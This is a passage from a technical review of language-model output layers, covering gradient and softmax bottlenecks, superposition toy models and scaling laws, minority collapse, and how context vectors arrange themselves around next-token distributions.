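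This makes scarce examples a serious alternative explanation, but the control task, unlike SpamLang, has no general rule, so the model must learn every pair in the shuffled list separately. A transformer that uses the same vectors for input and output could apply SpamLang's rule even to a token it had never seen, by passing the input vector through unchanged. Models of this kind also failed, and the number of sequences per token does not fully explain why.

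A more direct test would keep the number of sequences per token fixed as V grows. The smallest vocabulary had 625 sequences per token. Matching that ratio at the largest vocabulary would take about 82 million sequences, 128 times as many as Godey and Artzi used.

### Restricting the rank in a larger model

The two-billion-parameter runs from the last section are closer to ordinary training. Their training speed differs by up to 16-fold between ranks 32 and 4,096. Godey and Artzi attribute the whole difference to the gradient bottleneck, because all eight models have the same network before the output layer.

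But a lower rank also limits what the model can express. In addition, each restricted matrix is a product of two smaller matrices, and the size of each affects the gradient of the other. The best learning rate may therefore vary with the rank, but every run used 0.0003.

Murugan separated the forward and backward effects in much smaller models. One version predicted with the full output matrix and updated it in full, but sent the gradient back through a low-rank approximation of it. Another used a factorised output layer in both directions, as Godey and Artzi had done. Murugan tuned the learning rate for each version and averaged five runs.

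| Model | Rank kept | Increase in loss, backward only | Increase in loss, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 32, text bytes | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| d = 32, text bytes | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| d = 32, text bytes | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| d = 96, V = 8,192 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

The backward restriction alone accounts for between a third and just under half of the damage at half rank, and about two-thirds at rank 4. A narrower gradient therefore seems to slow learning, but the runs with factorised layers overstate its effect. Even the backward figures may be too high, because the low-rank approximation gives a gradient that no longer matches the model's predictions. The larger of these models has only 2.26 million parameters, so the proportions could be different in a model with two billion.

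Both sets of experiments also remove directions that a normal model has, so they do not test what would happen if more of the gradient got through than in a normal model. In the large runs, a weighted average of benchmark scores rose from 41.4 at rank 32 to 47.2 at rank 256, and then only to 49.4 at rank 4,096. If this trend continued, further dimensions would bring only modest gains at this amount of training.

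Attempts to send more of the error back to earlier layers have mostly failed. Godey and Artzi tried pushing the output matrix towards orthogonality, penalising misalignment with the full logit gradient, and sending the error back through a different matrix. All three slowed training. Murugan tried several extra routes for sending the error into earlier layers, and none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate.

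### New output layers

Some proposed output layers, including the mixture of softmaxes and MultiHashFormer, are designed to improve expressiveness, while others are designed to improve learning. Xue and colleagues credit MultiHashFormer's results mainly to a higher rank limit. That explanation is less certain because Basri and Jacobs proved that even a random output matrix can set the top probabilities accurately.

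With three billion parameters, MultiHashFormer correctly predicted the last word of a passage 37.3% of the time, compared with 28.6% for a standard model. This comparison may overstate the benefit, because the standard model did worse than its one-billion-parameter version and Xue and colleagues trained each model only once.

A higher rank limit does not remove the gradient bottleneck. Godey and Artzi point out that if an output layer computes all its logits from one context vector, the gradient for that context must pass back through the vector's d numbers, however complicated the layer is. This applies to both the mixture of softmaxes and MultiHashFormer.

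*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi) adds a copying layer, mainly to improve learning. Because a text has far fewer positions to copy from than the vocabulary has tokens, more of this layer's logit gradient survives backpropagation, up to 85% of its length at early positions. The error also directly reaches the context vectors of the positions the layer can copy from. Models with this layer solved SpamLang at every vocabulary size, but the task consists entirely of copying, so they could solve it without learning good output vectors.

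Two further tests by Godey and Artzi are more informative. In a model with 135 million parameters, the copying layer lowered the loss by 0.031. When they blocked the layer's gradient from reaching the rest of the network, the improvement shrank to 0.008, so most of the benefit came from training the network through the new layer. This fits the bottleneck explanation, but blocking the gradient also prevents the network from learning the features the copying layer needs.

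The other test used models that predict single bytes. They have 257 possible outputs and 576 dimensions, so there is no bottleneck. The copying layer did not improve them, which Godey and Artzi's explanation also predicts. But removing the bottleneck also removes the limit on expressiveness, and copying one byte saves a model much less work than copying a whole word.

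## Are output vectors in superposition?

Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network represent, say a network uses superposition when it represents more items than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. The items are usually features, meaning properties of the input such as being written in French. The theory predicts how the loss should depend on the number of dimensions and on how often each feature occurs, so one can test whether it also describes a vocabulary.

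### The toy model

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies superposition in a very small network. Its input is a list x of V feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into d numbers, h = Σ x_i w_i, where w_i is the vector of feature i. It then estimates each value as ReLU(⟨w_i, h⟩ + b_i). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b_i is a trainable constant called a bias. Training minimises the squared error of the estimates.

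When V exceeds d, the network can drop some features by giving them zero vectors, or it can let the vectors overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the two most important ones got perpendicular vectors and the other three got none. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, four features got vectors, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, all five got vectors, arranged in a pentagon.

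In their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the effect of sparsity with two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Storing one feature and outputting zero for the other gives an average squared error of p. If the network instead stores both, with vectors 1 and −1, h is the first feature minus the second, and ReLU recovers both values unless both are 1. In that case h is 0 and both estimates are off by 1, so the average squared error is 2p². Storing both therefore gives a smaller error whenever p is below 1/2, and the error is 50 times smaller at p = 0.01. If a network that stores only one feature outputs the other's average value instead of zero, its error falls slightly, and storing both is better only when p is below 1/3.

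### A vocabulary as a set of features

If we treat tokens as features, they are very sparse, because only one token follows each context. They also differ greatly in frequency. Liu and colleagues counted a million tokens for each combination of four text collections and four tokenizers. The frequencies followed a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α close to 1.

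But an output layer does not reconstruct its own input, as the toy model does. The toy model uses the same vectors to compress the features and to recover them, whereas a language model computes its context vector with many layers. Softmax also makes each token's probability depend on the logits of all the other tokens. A feature with a zero vector is missing from the toy model's output, but a token with a zero vector still has a logit of 0 and receives some probability.

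A zero output vector isn't special in a language model, because only the differences between output vectors affect its probabilities. Giving several tokens the same vector is the counterpart of dropping them, and it makes their probabilities equal in every context.

### Dropping rare features

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu and colleagues used the toy model to study how the loss depends on d. Feature i is active with probability p_i, and an active feature has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. By default, the probabilities add up to 1, so one feature is active on average. The loss is the squared error summed over all features. Most runs had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, and a larger set had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions.

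Weight decay controlled whether the network dropped features. Positive weight decay shrinks every vector at each step, so a feature keeps its vector only if that vector lowers the loss enough. Liu and colleagues also used a negative setting, which pulls every vector towards length 1. The lengths clustered near 0 and near 1, so they counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. With enough positive weight decay, the network represented roughly d features, which they call weak superposition. With negative weight decay, it represented nearly all the features, which they call strong superposition.

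In the weak regime, nearly all of the loss comes from the dropped features. Each one contributes its probability times 4/3, the mean square of an active value, so

loss ≈ (4/3) · Σ p_i over the dropped features.

If the network keeps the d most frequent features and α is above 1, this sum falls roughly as 1/d^(α−1) as long as V is much larger than d. The loss falls slowly when α is only slightly above 1. For example, doubling d lowers it by only 13% when α = 1.2. When the frequencies did not follow a power law, neither did the loss.

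A language model in this regime would perform badly. With α = 1 and the sizes of Llama 3.1 8B, the 124,160 tokens outside the top 4,096 would account for about 28% of all text.

### Keeping every feature

In the strong regime, the loss comes from overlap between feature vectors. If only feature j is active, with value v, then feature i receives v⟨w_i, w_j⟩ plus its bias. The squared error is therefore on the order of the squared overlap, which is about 1/d when many vectors share d dimensions. In the runs with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues found that the loss fell roughly as 1/d whether the frequency curve was exponential, power-law or linear, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 respectively.

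Nobody has solved this model exactly, but Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, derived an approximate loss for equally frequent features by treating the overlaps as random. If E features are active on average and every feature has a vector, the total squared error is about

(2/3) · E² · ln(V/E) / d.

The logarithm comes from the biases. Each inactive feature receives a little random interference from the active ones, and a negative bias keeps its output at zero. With more inactive features, some will receive unusually strong interference, so the biases have to be more negative. These more negative biases distort the values of the active features.

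Guo and colleagues also found that changing the width alone can move the network from one regime to the other. Below a width of the order of E ln(V/E), dropping some features gives a lower loss than keeping them all and accepting the interference. For one active token and Llama's vocabulary, this expression is about 12, far below the model's width of 4,096. The derivation assumes many active features, so 12 is only a rough guide, but it is close to the 24 dimensions that the earlier softmax calculation required.

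*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves conditions under which the toy model's decoder can identify exactly which features are active. With random vectors, it can identify every set of up to about √(d/ln V) active features, ignoring a constant factor. If the active features are also random and the vectors form a nearly tight frame with small overlaps, it can usually identify about d/ln V. These theorems show that good solutions exist but do not cover which solution training reaches.

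### The d²/2 count and the exponent rule

In the strong regime, some features were represented better than others. Liu and colleagues found that frequent features tended to have vectors slightly longer than 1 and rare features slightly shorter. About d²/2 vectors were longer than 1, or all V when V was smaller than that. The mean squared overlap among these longer vectors was close to the Welch limit. Shorter vectors overlapped more, and their mean squared overlap was near 1 in some runs.

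Liu and colleagues chose d²/2 because it is roughly the maximum size of an equiangular tight frame. But the longer vectors did not form such a frame, and vectors can have a low average overlap without forming one. The match with d²/2 is therefore an observation, and no one has derived d²/2 as a limit for this model.

It does suggest what happens when frequencies fall steeply. Suppose the features beyond rank d²/2 have overlaps that do not shrink as d grows. Their loss is then proportional to their total probability, which for α above 1 falls as 1/d^(2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues found that the measured exponent of the loss was close to

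max(1, 2(α − 1)).

The exponent is therefore 1 for α up to 1.5 and rises to 2 at α = 2. This rule is surprising because when a loss is the sum of two power laws, the one that falls more slowly eventually dominates, which would give the smaller exponent instead of the larger. Liu and colleagues suggest that with steep frequencies, training mainly reduces the error of the most frequent features, so most of the remaining loss comes from rare ones. They observed the rule but did not derive it.

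The difference may not matter for language models, since α is close to 1. The count d²/2 also exceeds the vocabularies of both GPT-2 Small and Llama. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with d²/2 always larger than V, the exponent stayed near 1 for α below 1.5. For larger α, it rose less than the rule predicts.

### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues examined GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. No output vector had length zero, which they take as evidence of strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between output vectors scaled roughly as 1/d, although the data were noisy and the researchers did not fit a line to them.

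They also measured the loss of each model on four text collections and fitted it with

loss = C/d^a + constant.

The fit used the same C and a for all the models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent inferred from published results for Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study the effects of size and data, was 0.88 ± 0.06.

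The measured overlaps and lengths are weak evidence that training packed the output vectors well. Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so an untrained output layer could pass this test. Nonzero lengths do not show that a model can distinguish its tokens either, because many tokens could share the same nonzero vector.

The spread of the absolute overlaps would be more informative, since it is zero in an equiangular tight frame. In the toy model, Liu and colleagues found less spread among the longer vectors than among random vectors when frequencies were similar, but sometimes found more spread when α was large. They didn't report this comparison for the language models.

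The fitted loss exponent is better evidence because it does not follow from how the vectors are initialized. However, Guo and colleagues derive a 1/d loss from random overlaps alone, so even a perfect match would not require learned packing. Liu and colleagues also cite a theory without superposition, in which many parameters do the same task with independent errors, and averaging those errors makes the loss fall inversely with width. They think this applies mainly to networks with more parameters than the task needs. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what makes the whole network's loss scale.

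### How large is the effect?

An explanation of the loss should also account for its size. The cross-entropy version of Liu and colleagues' argument uses nearly the same setting as the earlier formula for how much overlap increases the loss. With Llama's sizes, random overlaps and a logit scale of 20, that formula gives an increase of only about 0.000013, less than a two-thousandth of the improvement from the copying layer in the last section.

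Overlap matters more at lower logit scales. At a scale of 10 it adds about 0.010 to the loss, but the right token's probability is then only 0.145. Liu and colleagues argue that ambiguous text keeps the logits from growing large enough to remove this part of the loss. That is plausible, but their calculation has only one right token, while an ambiguous context has several. The 1/d term in real models may therefore come mostly from the difficulty of raising several tokens' logits at once, which would fit the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues. This difficulty would also depend on d, but it needs a different derivation.

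### Separating width from depth

Wider language models usually have more layers. In the Chinchilla family, the parameter count grows as d^2.52. The parameter count is also roughly proportional to d² times the number of layers, so the number of layers grows roughly as the square root of d. An exponent fitted to width alone therefore includes some of the effect of depth.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) fitted about 200 Chinchilla results with separate terms for width, depth and the amount of data. The exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. This fit supports a 1/d term more strongly than the earlier one, but it relies on one model family and a formula with seven free parameters.

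In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fixed both exponents at 1 and fitted the formula to Pythia. The fit was reasonably good, but they had only six models to determine three unknowns, and they describe this evidence for width and depth as less conclusive. They also discuss rival theories that trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the data, as in weak superposition. They suggest that both kinds of theory could be right at different stages of training.

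Their formula predicts that the best shape for a given number of parameters has a width term twice as large as its depth term. The loss is quite flat near this optimum. Tripling the ratio of width to depth, or dividing it by three, raises the sum of the two terms by only 12–16%, which makes the terms hard to tell apart in practice.

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, used the same flatness as an objection to superposition. If a wide, shallow model and a narrow, deep one have the same number of parameters, the same loss and the same features, they must pack different numbers of features into each dimension, even though feature sparsity depends only on the data. The formula with separate terms gives a possible answer for the output layer. The narrow model's V output vectors overlap more, but its extra layers can make up for this by computing better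 context vectors.

The formula also implies that the best depth grows as the cube root of the number of parameters. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small models in 152 shapes and found that the best depth grew faster, with an exponent of 0.46. Their models had at most 50 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 256 bytes, so this is weak evidence about output layers with far more tokens than dimensions.

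### Frequent tokens

The average overlap hides differences between tokens. Shi and colleagues measure how much of the space each vector takes up as ‖w_i‖⁴ divided by the sum of the squared inner products of w_i with every vector, including itself. The result is 1 for a vector perpendicular to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an isolated opposite pair, and 2/5 for each corner of a pentagon. These values add up to at most d, so the average for Llama's tokens is at most 0.03 of a dimension.

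Using a related measure, Guo and colleagues found that frequent features have larger shares and less interference. This lowers the total loss, because the features that occur most often have less error.

The toy models give conflicting results on how a feature's frequency affects the length of its vector. Frequent features had longer vectors in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, but shorter ones among the represented features in those of Guo and colleagues. Guo and colleagues explain their result through the biases. A frequent feature receives less interference, so it needs a less negative bias and less extra length to compensate for that bias. Their feature frequencies were also much more even than those of Liu and colleagues, with an exponent of 0.2 in the run they show. Neither result applies directly to a softmax layer without biases or ReLU.

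The unconstrained features model gives a more relevant prediction. Consider a token that follows a share f of N contexts, and ignore its overlap with other tokens. Let its output vector have length a and its context vectors length b, so that its logit is s = ab. The token then contributes

f · loss(s) + (λ/2)a² + (ρNf/2)b²

to the total, where λ and ρ are the strengths of the length penalties. For a given logit, the two penalties have the smallest sum when they are equal, which gives

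a² = s · √(ρNf/λ).

The best logit also rises with f, so a token 10,000 times as frequent as another should have an output vector more than ten times as long.

Language models normalise their context vectors, so this formula does not apply exactly. Frequent tokens should still get longer vectors, because lengthening their vectors improves more predictions for the same penalty. Ambiguity reduces this effect, because a frequent word such as "the" often competes with other plausible words, and a very large logit would then be wrong.

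### Minority collapse

The same penalties can make rare tokens merge. Suppose two tokens have identical output vectors, each follows a share f of the contexts, and all of those contexts have the same context vector. Now suppose we move the two output vectors by ε in opposite directions along an unused dimension, and move each token's context vectors by η in the direction its output vector moved.

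In its own contexts, each token's logit rises by εη and the other's falls by εη. To leading order, this lowers the average loss by 2fεη. The longer vectors raise the penalties by λε² + ρNfη². The best choice of η is ε/(ρN), and with it the separation is worthwhile only if

f > λρN.

If the tokens are rarer than this, the harm from a small separation outweighs the benefit, and they stay merged. The calculation assumes a free dimension, so tokens can merge even when there is room to separate them. In a crowded space, separating them would also interfere with other tokens.

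Fang, He and colleagues (2021) discovered this effect and named it minority collapse in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They used a similar model that caps the average squared lengths of the vectors instead of penalising them. They proved that the output vectors of the rare classes become identical as the imbalance between frequent and rare classes grows without limit. In their experiments, the vectors already merged at a finite imbalance.

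Token frequencies are extremely unbalanced. If α is 1, the most frequent token in Llama's vocabulary makes up about 8% of text and the rarest about 0.00006%. If λρN were 0.00001, for instance, tokens ranked below about 8,100th would be rare enough to merge. The threshold for a real language model is unknown, since its context vectors are not free variables and have no length penalty of their own, and it could be so low that no tokens merge.

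Merged tokens would usually share a nonzero vector, because training on contexts followed by frequent tokens pushes the vectors of all rare tokens away in the same direction. The nonzero lengths that Liu and colleagues measured therefore cannot rule out minority collapse. Detecting it would require looking for rare tokens whose output vectors are nearly identical in both direction and length.

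## Why do context vectors not collapse to one point per token?

In a collapsed image classifier, all images of a class have the same feature vector. Similarly, in a collapsed language model, all contexts that come before "tea" would share one context vector, and all contexts that come before "coffee" would share another.

Context vectors do not collapse to one point per token because different tokens can follow the same context. Some texts continue "She poured herself a cup of" with "tea" and others with "coffee", but the network computes the same vector for this context every time. Under complete collapse, the points for "tea" and "coffee" would have to coincide. So would the points for any other two tokens that can follow the same context, and chains of such pairs connect nearly the whole vocabulary. Nearly all contexts would then share one vector, and the model would predict the same probabilities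 for all of them.

Suppose a language has only the tokens "tea", "coffee" and "milk", and three equally common contexts. Each context allows a different pair of tokens, both equally likely. A model that tells the contexts apart can reach an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A fully collapsed model has to give each token a probability of 1/3, so its loss is ln 3, or 1.10.

### Possible and impossible tokens

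Zhao, Behnia and colleagues worked out how context vectors are arranged, instead of collapsing, when more than one token can follow a context (*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, 2024). They changed the unconstrained features model so that all occurrences of a context share one free vector. The target for each context is the distribution of tokens that follow it in the training data. A token is possible in a context if it follows that context at least once, and impossible otherwise.

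Zhao, Behnia and colleagues let the strength of the model's length penalties go to zero, as a stand-in for very long training. The loss then approaches its lowest possible value, which places two demands on the logits of each context:

- The difference between the logits of two possible tokens a and b must approach ln(p_a/p_b), so that their probabilities have the right ratio.
- The lead of every possible token over every impossible one must grow without limit, so that the probabilities of the impossible tokens approach zero.

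The logit matrix splits into a finite part, which sets the odds among possible tokens, and a growing part, which separates possible tokens from impossible ones. In each context, the growing part gives all possible tokens the same logit, at least 1 higher than that of any impossible token. Among the matrices that meet these conditions, it has the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). The nuclear norm appears because it equals the smallest length penalty, ½‖W‖² + ½‖H‖², over all output vectors W and context vectors H that produce a given logit matrix.

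The growing part depends on which tokens can come next, but not on how often each one does. As it comes to dominate, the vectors for contexts with the same possible next tokens converge to the same direction, even if those tokens' probabilities differ. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues call this subspace collapse.

### Three tokens in the plane

In the three-token language, the theory gives output vectors that form a simplex. Scaled to length 1, they can be (0.87, 0.5) for "tea", (−0.87, 0.5) for "coffee" and (0, −1) for "milk". Two contexts can both allow "tea" and "coffee" but never "milk", with odds of 3 to 1 for "tea" in the first and 3 to 1 for "coffee" in the second.

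For a context vector (x, y), the logit of "tea" minus that of "coffee" is √3 · x, so x must be ln 3/√3, or about 0.63, for the first context and −0.63 for the second. These values are the finite part and stay fixed. The logits of "tea" and "coffee" exceed that of "milk" by 1.5y on average, so y has to keep growing.

| y | "tea" in the first context | "coffee" | "milk" | Angle between the two context vectors |
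|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.684 | 0.228 | 0.088 | 65° |
| 4 | 0.749 | 0.250 | 0.001 | 18° |
| 8 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.000003 | 9° |

Both context vectors turn towards the direction opposite "milk", but their predictions remain different. In the theory, the output vectors lengthen during training, so a smaller x gives the same odds and the two context vectors also move closer together.

The shared direction is 60 degrees from both "tea" and "coffee". Zhao, Behnia and colleagues solved the general symmetric case, in which every set of k tokens is the possible set of one context. The output vectors again form a simplex, and each context vector points along the sum of its possible tokens' output vectors. The cosine between a context vector and each of those output vectors is

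√((V − k) / (k(V − 1))).

The paper's formula differs from this when k is above 1. For two plausible tokens in a vocabulary of three, it gives a cosine of 1, which would require the context vector to point in two directions at once. In a large vocabulary the correct cosine is close to 1/√k, so a context with two plausible tokens lies about 45 degrees from each.

This example also shows how much context vectors of the same token can differ in a perfect model. With even odds, the contexts before "tea" have two directions 120 degrees apart, one shared with "coffee" and one with "milk". Their average points exactly along the output vector of "tea", so self-duality holds, but the average is half as long as the context vectors. A quarter of the total variance therefore lies between tokens, and three quarters among contexts of the same token. In the general symmetric case, the share within tokens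 is about 1 − 1/k for a large vocabulary.

### How closely networks follow the theory

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues tested subspace collapse with a four-layer transformer and about 400 distinct contexts derived from TinyStories. The model had 128 dimensions and a vocabulary of 104 tokens, and they trained it until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the minimum. The vectors of contexts with the same possible next tokens were closely aligned. However, they had created many of these contexts by replacing words with synonyms, so similarity of meaning could also explain the alignment.

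A 12-layer model trained on 100 unedited stories showed the same pattern. In another test, which used single characters as tokens, contexts that ended in the same characters had similar vectors even when different characters could follow them. The network may be unable to separate inputs that look alike.

Ordinary training also stops far from the limit. Zucchet and colleagues solved the training dynamics for one context with k equally likely tokens and free logits. Late in training, the logit lead of these tokens over impossible ones grows only as the logarithm of training time t. The probability of impossible tokens falls roughly as k/t, so at any given time a context with ten plausible tokens gives impossible tokens about ten times as much probability as a context with one. Their small transformers also gave too much probability to tokens that could not follow.

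### When there are fewer dimensions than tokens

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues assume in their proofs that the hidden dimension d is at least the vocabulary size V, though they note that V − 1 would be enough. With fewer dimensions, the softmax bottleneck limits the rank of the logit matrix, and the rank of the growing part that the theory describes may exceed that limit.

One part of the argument does not require a minimum hidden dimension. Suppose the output vectors are fixed and some context vector gives all the possible next tokens the same score, higher than every other token's. Among the context vectors that do this with a lead of at least 1, exactly one is the shortest, and it depends only on which tokens are possible. As the length penalty goes to zero, the vectors of all contexts with the same possible tokens converge in direction to this shortest vector, whatever the probabilities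 of those tokens.

By the 2k theorem of Zucchet and colleagues, suitable output vectors allow a tie among any set of up to d/2 tokens. The split into finite and growing parts can therefore still occur when d is far below V, but the output vectors cannot form a simplex. Nobody has worked out which arrangement training would produce instead.

The only direct experiment tests a mild shortage of dimensions. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer with 64 dimensions for the same 104 tokens. The loss fell more slowly than with 128 dimensions, but the context vectors were arranged similarly. This model had fewer than two tokens per dimension, far fewer than real language models have.

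*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) offers indirect evidence from ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with far more tokens than dimensions. If the growing part dominates the output matrix, the distinctions among plausible tokens might lie in the directions that this matrix amplifies least. Xu examined the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. They held several times 5% of the squared length of the difference between the output vectors of the two most likely tokens.

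Xu also replaced the part of the context vector in these directions with its average over many texts. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, a small shift between the logits for "cup" and "glass" can change the prediction while almost all other logits stay the same.

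This fits the theory only in part. Most of the effect comes from frequent tokens in general. Two tokens drawn according to their frequency already differed in the weakest directions 7 to 11 times as much as two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and the two leading candidates differed only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the pair drawn by frequency. The theory also predicts that the strongest directions specialise in excluding impossible tokens, which Xu did not find. And the theory does not always imply weak directions, since in the symmetric case the output matrix amplifies every direction equally.

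### Contexts that never repeat

The argument so far relies on contexts that occur more than once. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that long contexts are almost always unique. A unique context has exactly one next token in the training data. If a model could place every training context freely, nothing would keep the context vectors from collapsing to one point per next token.

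In one experiment, small transformers were trained on three artificial languages in which every input has one correct label. In the simplest language, each input has an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. Its label combines the colour and shape, such as "red circle". There were 800 inputs and eight labels. After about 30 passes over the data, inputs with the same colour or shape had similar vectors even if their labels differed. After 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened, and the vectors had moved towards one point per label, with the points equally far apart.

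In the third language, which had 16 labels and a nested grammar, models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of the early structure than wider models did. A simplex of 16 points needs 15 dimensions, so lack of space could explain the result for 8 dimensions but not for 16.

Language models usually train on each text only once or a few times, and they have to predict text that was not in their training data. They most plausibly avoid this kind of collapse because they treat similar contexts alike. Thousands of different stories may contain a scene where someone pours a hot drink, and the network treats these as a single context with several possible continuations. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis leave open how their results would change if the model trained only on new data.

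### How the variance divides in trained models

The earlier figure of 79–91% for the variance among contexts of the same token comes from Abrahao's measurements on Wikipedia text. The 14 models belong to the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The measurements covered about 500 frequent tokens, and eight further runs covered about 25,000. Abrahao took the hidden states from the second-to-last layer, so they are close but not identical to the context vectors.

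Abrahao computed the class mean for every token, then grouped the class means into ten categories with a standard clustering algorithm. The difference between a hidden state and the overall mean is the sum of three steps: from the overall mean to the category's mean, from there to the token's class mean, and from there to the hidden state. The average squared lengths of these steps add up exactly to the total variance.

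| Model | Among contexts of the same token | Among tokens of the same category | Among categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

Only GPT-2 XL falls outside the 79–91% range, and its category means lie almost along a single line. The share within tokens did not change consistently with model size, and the runs with 25,000 tokens gave nearly the same shares.

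Abrahao interprets the variance within tokens as stored information about the context. A high share of variance within tokens is not enough to establish this, because the share is even higher in an untrained network. In the OLMo-2 model that Abrahao also examined, it was 98.8% before training, when the hidden states carried almost no information about the next token. Training lowers the share, and the question is why it remains so far above zero.

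Ambiguity could explain a value of this size. In the symmetric case above, a share of 79–91% corresponds to contexts with about 5 to 11 equally likely next tokens. The comparison is rough because real contexts vary in ambiguity and hidden states also carry information that does not affect the next token.

### The information floor

Abrahao proved a limit on how closely context vectors can cluster. For two tokens, a and b, and a collection of contexts, let q be the probability that the model gives to a when the choice is only between a and b, and let q̄ be the average of q over the contexts. The conditional information I, defined as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from q̄, measures how much this choice depends on the context. It is zero if q is the same in every context.

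The output layer sets q through the margin, the logit of a minus the logit of b. The margin equals ⟨u, h⟩, where u = w_a − w_b, and q is the logistic function of it. The proof has three steps:

1. For two outcomes, the divergence of q from q̄ is at most (q − q̄)²/(q̄(1 − q̄)). Averaging over contexts shows that the variance of q is at least q̄(1 − q̄) · I.
2. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4. The variance of q is therefore at most 1/16 of the variance of the margin.
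3. The variance of ⟨u, h⟩ is at most ‖u‖² · D, where D is the average squared distance of the context vectors from their mean.

Together they give

D ≥ 16 · q̄(1 − q̄) · I / ‖w_a − w_b‖².

Suppose the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, with the rest going to "coffee". Then q̄ is 0.5 and I is 0.37. If the two output vectors are a distance of 1 apart, the bound requires D to be at least 1.47. The log-odds of "tea" over "coffee" are +2.2 in one half and −2.2 in the other, so D must actually be at least 4.4, about three times the bound.

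The floor is even looser for confident predictions. The quantity I cannot exceed ln 2, so the floor on the variance of the margin is never above 2.8, whereas equally common margins of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. The corresponding floor on the spread of the context vectors falls as the output vectors move apart, so if the output vectors can grow without limit, the context vectors can still come arbitrarily close together.

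The theorem in Abrahao's *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* is weaker than the title suggests. It rules out collapse to one point per category, but not to one point per token, because Abrahao applies the variance floor to all the contexts of a category together. If all the "tea" contexts sat at one point and all the "coffee" contexts at another, the distance between the two points would provide the required variance.

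The same three steps, however, work for any collection of contexts, such as the contexts that come before "tea". In some of these contexts the likely alternative is "coffee", and in others it is "milk". If we take "coffee" and "milk" as the two tokens, q varies greatly among these contexts, so their vectors must differ. Contexts that come before the same token therefore cannot share a point if the model's predictions in them differ.

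The proof covers only two tokens at a time. Abrahao conjectures a similar floor for the joint choice among m tokens, but expects its constant to shrink roughly as 1/m² when the tokens are about equally common. By that estimate, the floor for a category of 500 tokens would be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker than for two.

### What the tests of the floor show

Abrahao tested the inequality on 286 pairs of tokens in four models, taking the dominant pair of each category. The inequality held for every pair, as the proof guarantees. The variance of the margin was typically 21 times its lower bound. Across the pairs, the rank correlation between this variance and the conditional information was 0.94. A strong correlation is expected, because both quantities come from the same logits and are larger when the model's choice varies more.

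In a second, more informative test, Abrahao compared each category's conditional information with the spread of the class means, which comes from the hidden states. The correlation was positive in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming categories, and between 0.58 and 0.85 wherever there were more than ten categories. It remained strong after controlling for the category's frequency, its number of tokens and how evenly those tokens occur.

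The relationship also held between models. With parts of speech as the categories, one model's conditional information predicted the spread of class means in another for all 12 ordered pairs of models, with a median correlation of 0.76. The relationship must therefore reflect a shared property of language, not just the arithmetic of one model's logits.

But the variance within tokens showed no consistent relationship with the conditional information. The tests support an informational explanation only for the 4–13% of variance that lies among tokens of the same category. Explaining the 79–91% within tokens would require measuring how the predictions vary among contexts of the same token.

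### Category size and weight decay

Abrahao also studied the output vectors of whole categories. If category k has n_k different tokens with average output vector m_k, the total weight-decay penalty on the output vectors is proportional to

Σ_k n_k ‖m_k‖² + Σ_j ‖w_j − m_k(j)‖²,

where k(j) is the category of token j. Moving a whole category away from the origin therefore costs an amount proportional to its number of distinct tokens. How often the category occurs in text affects the prediction loss but not this cost.

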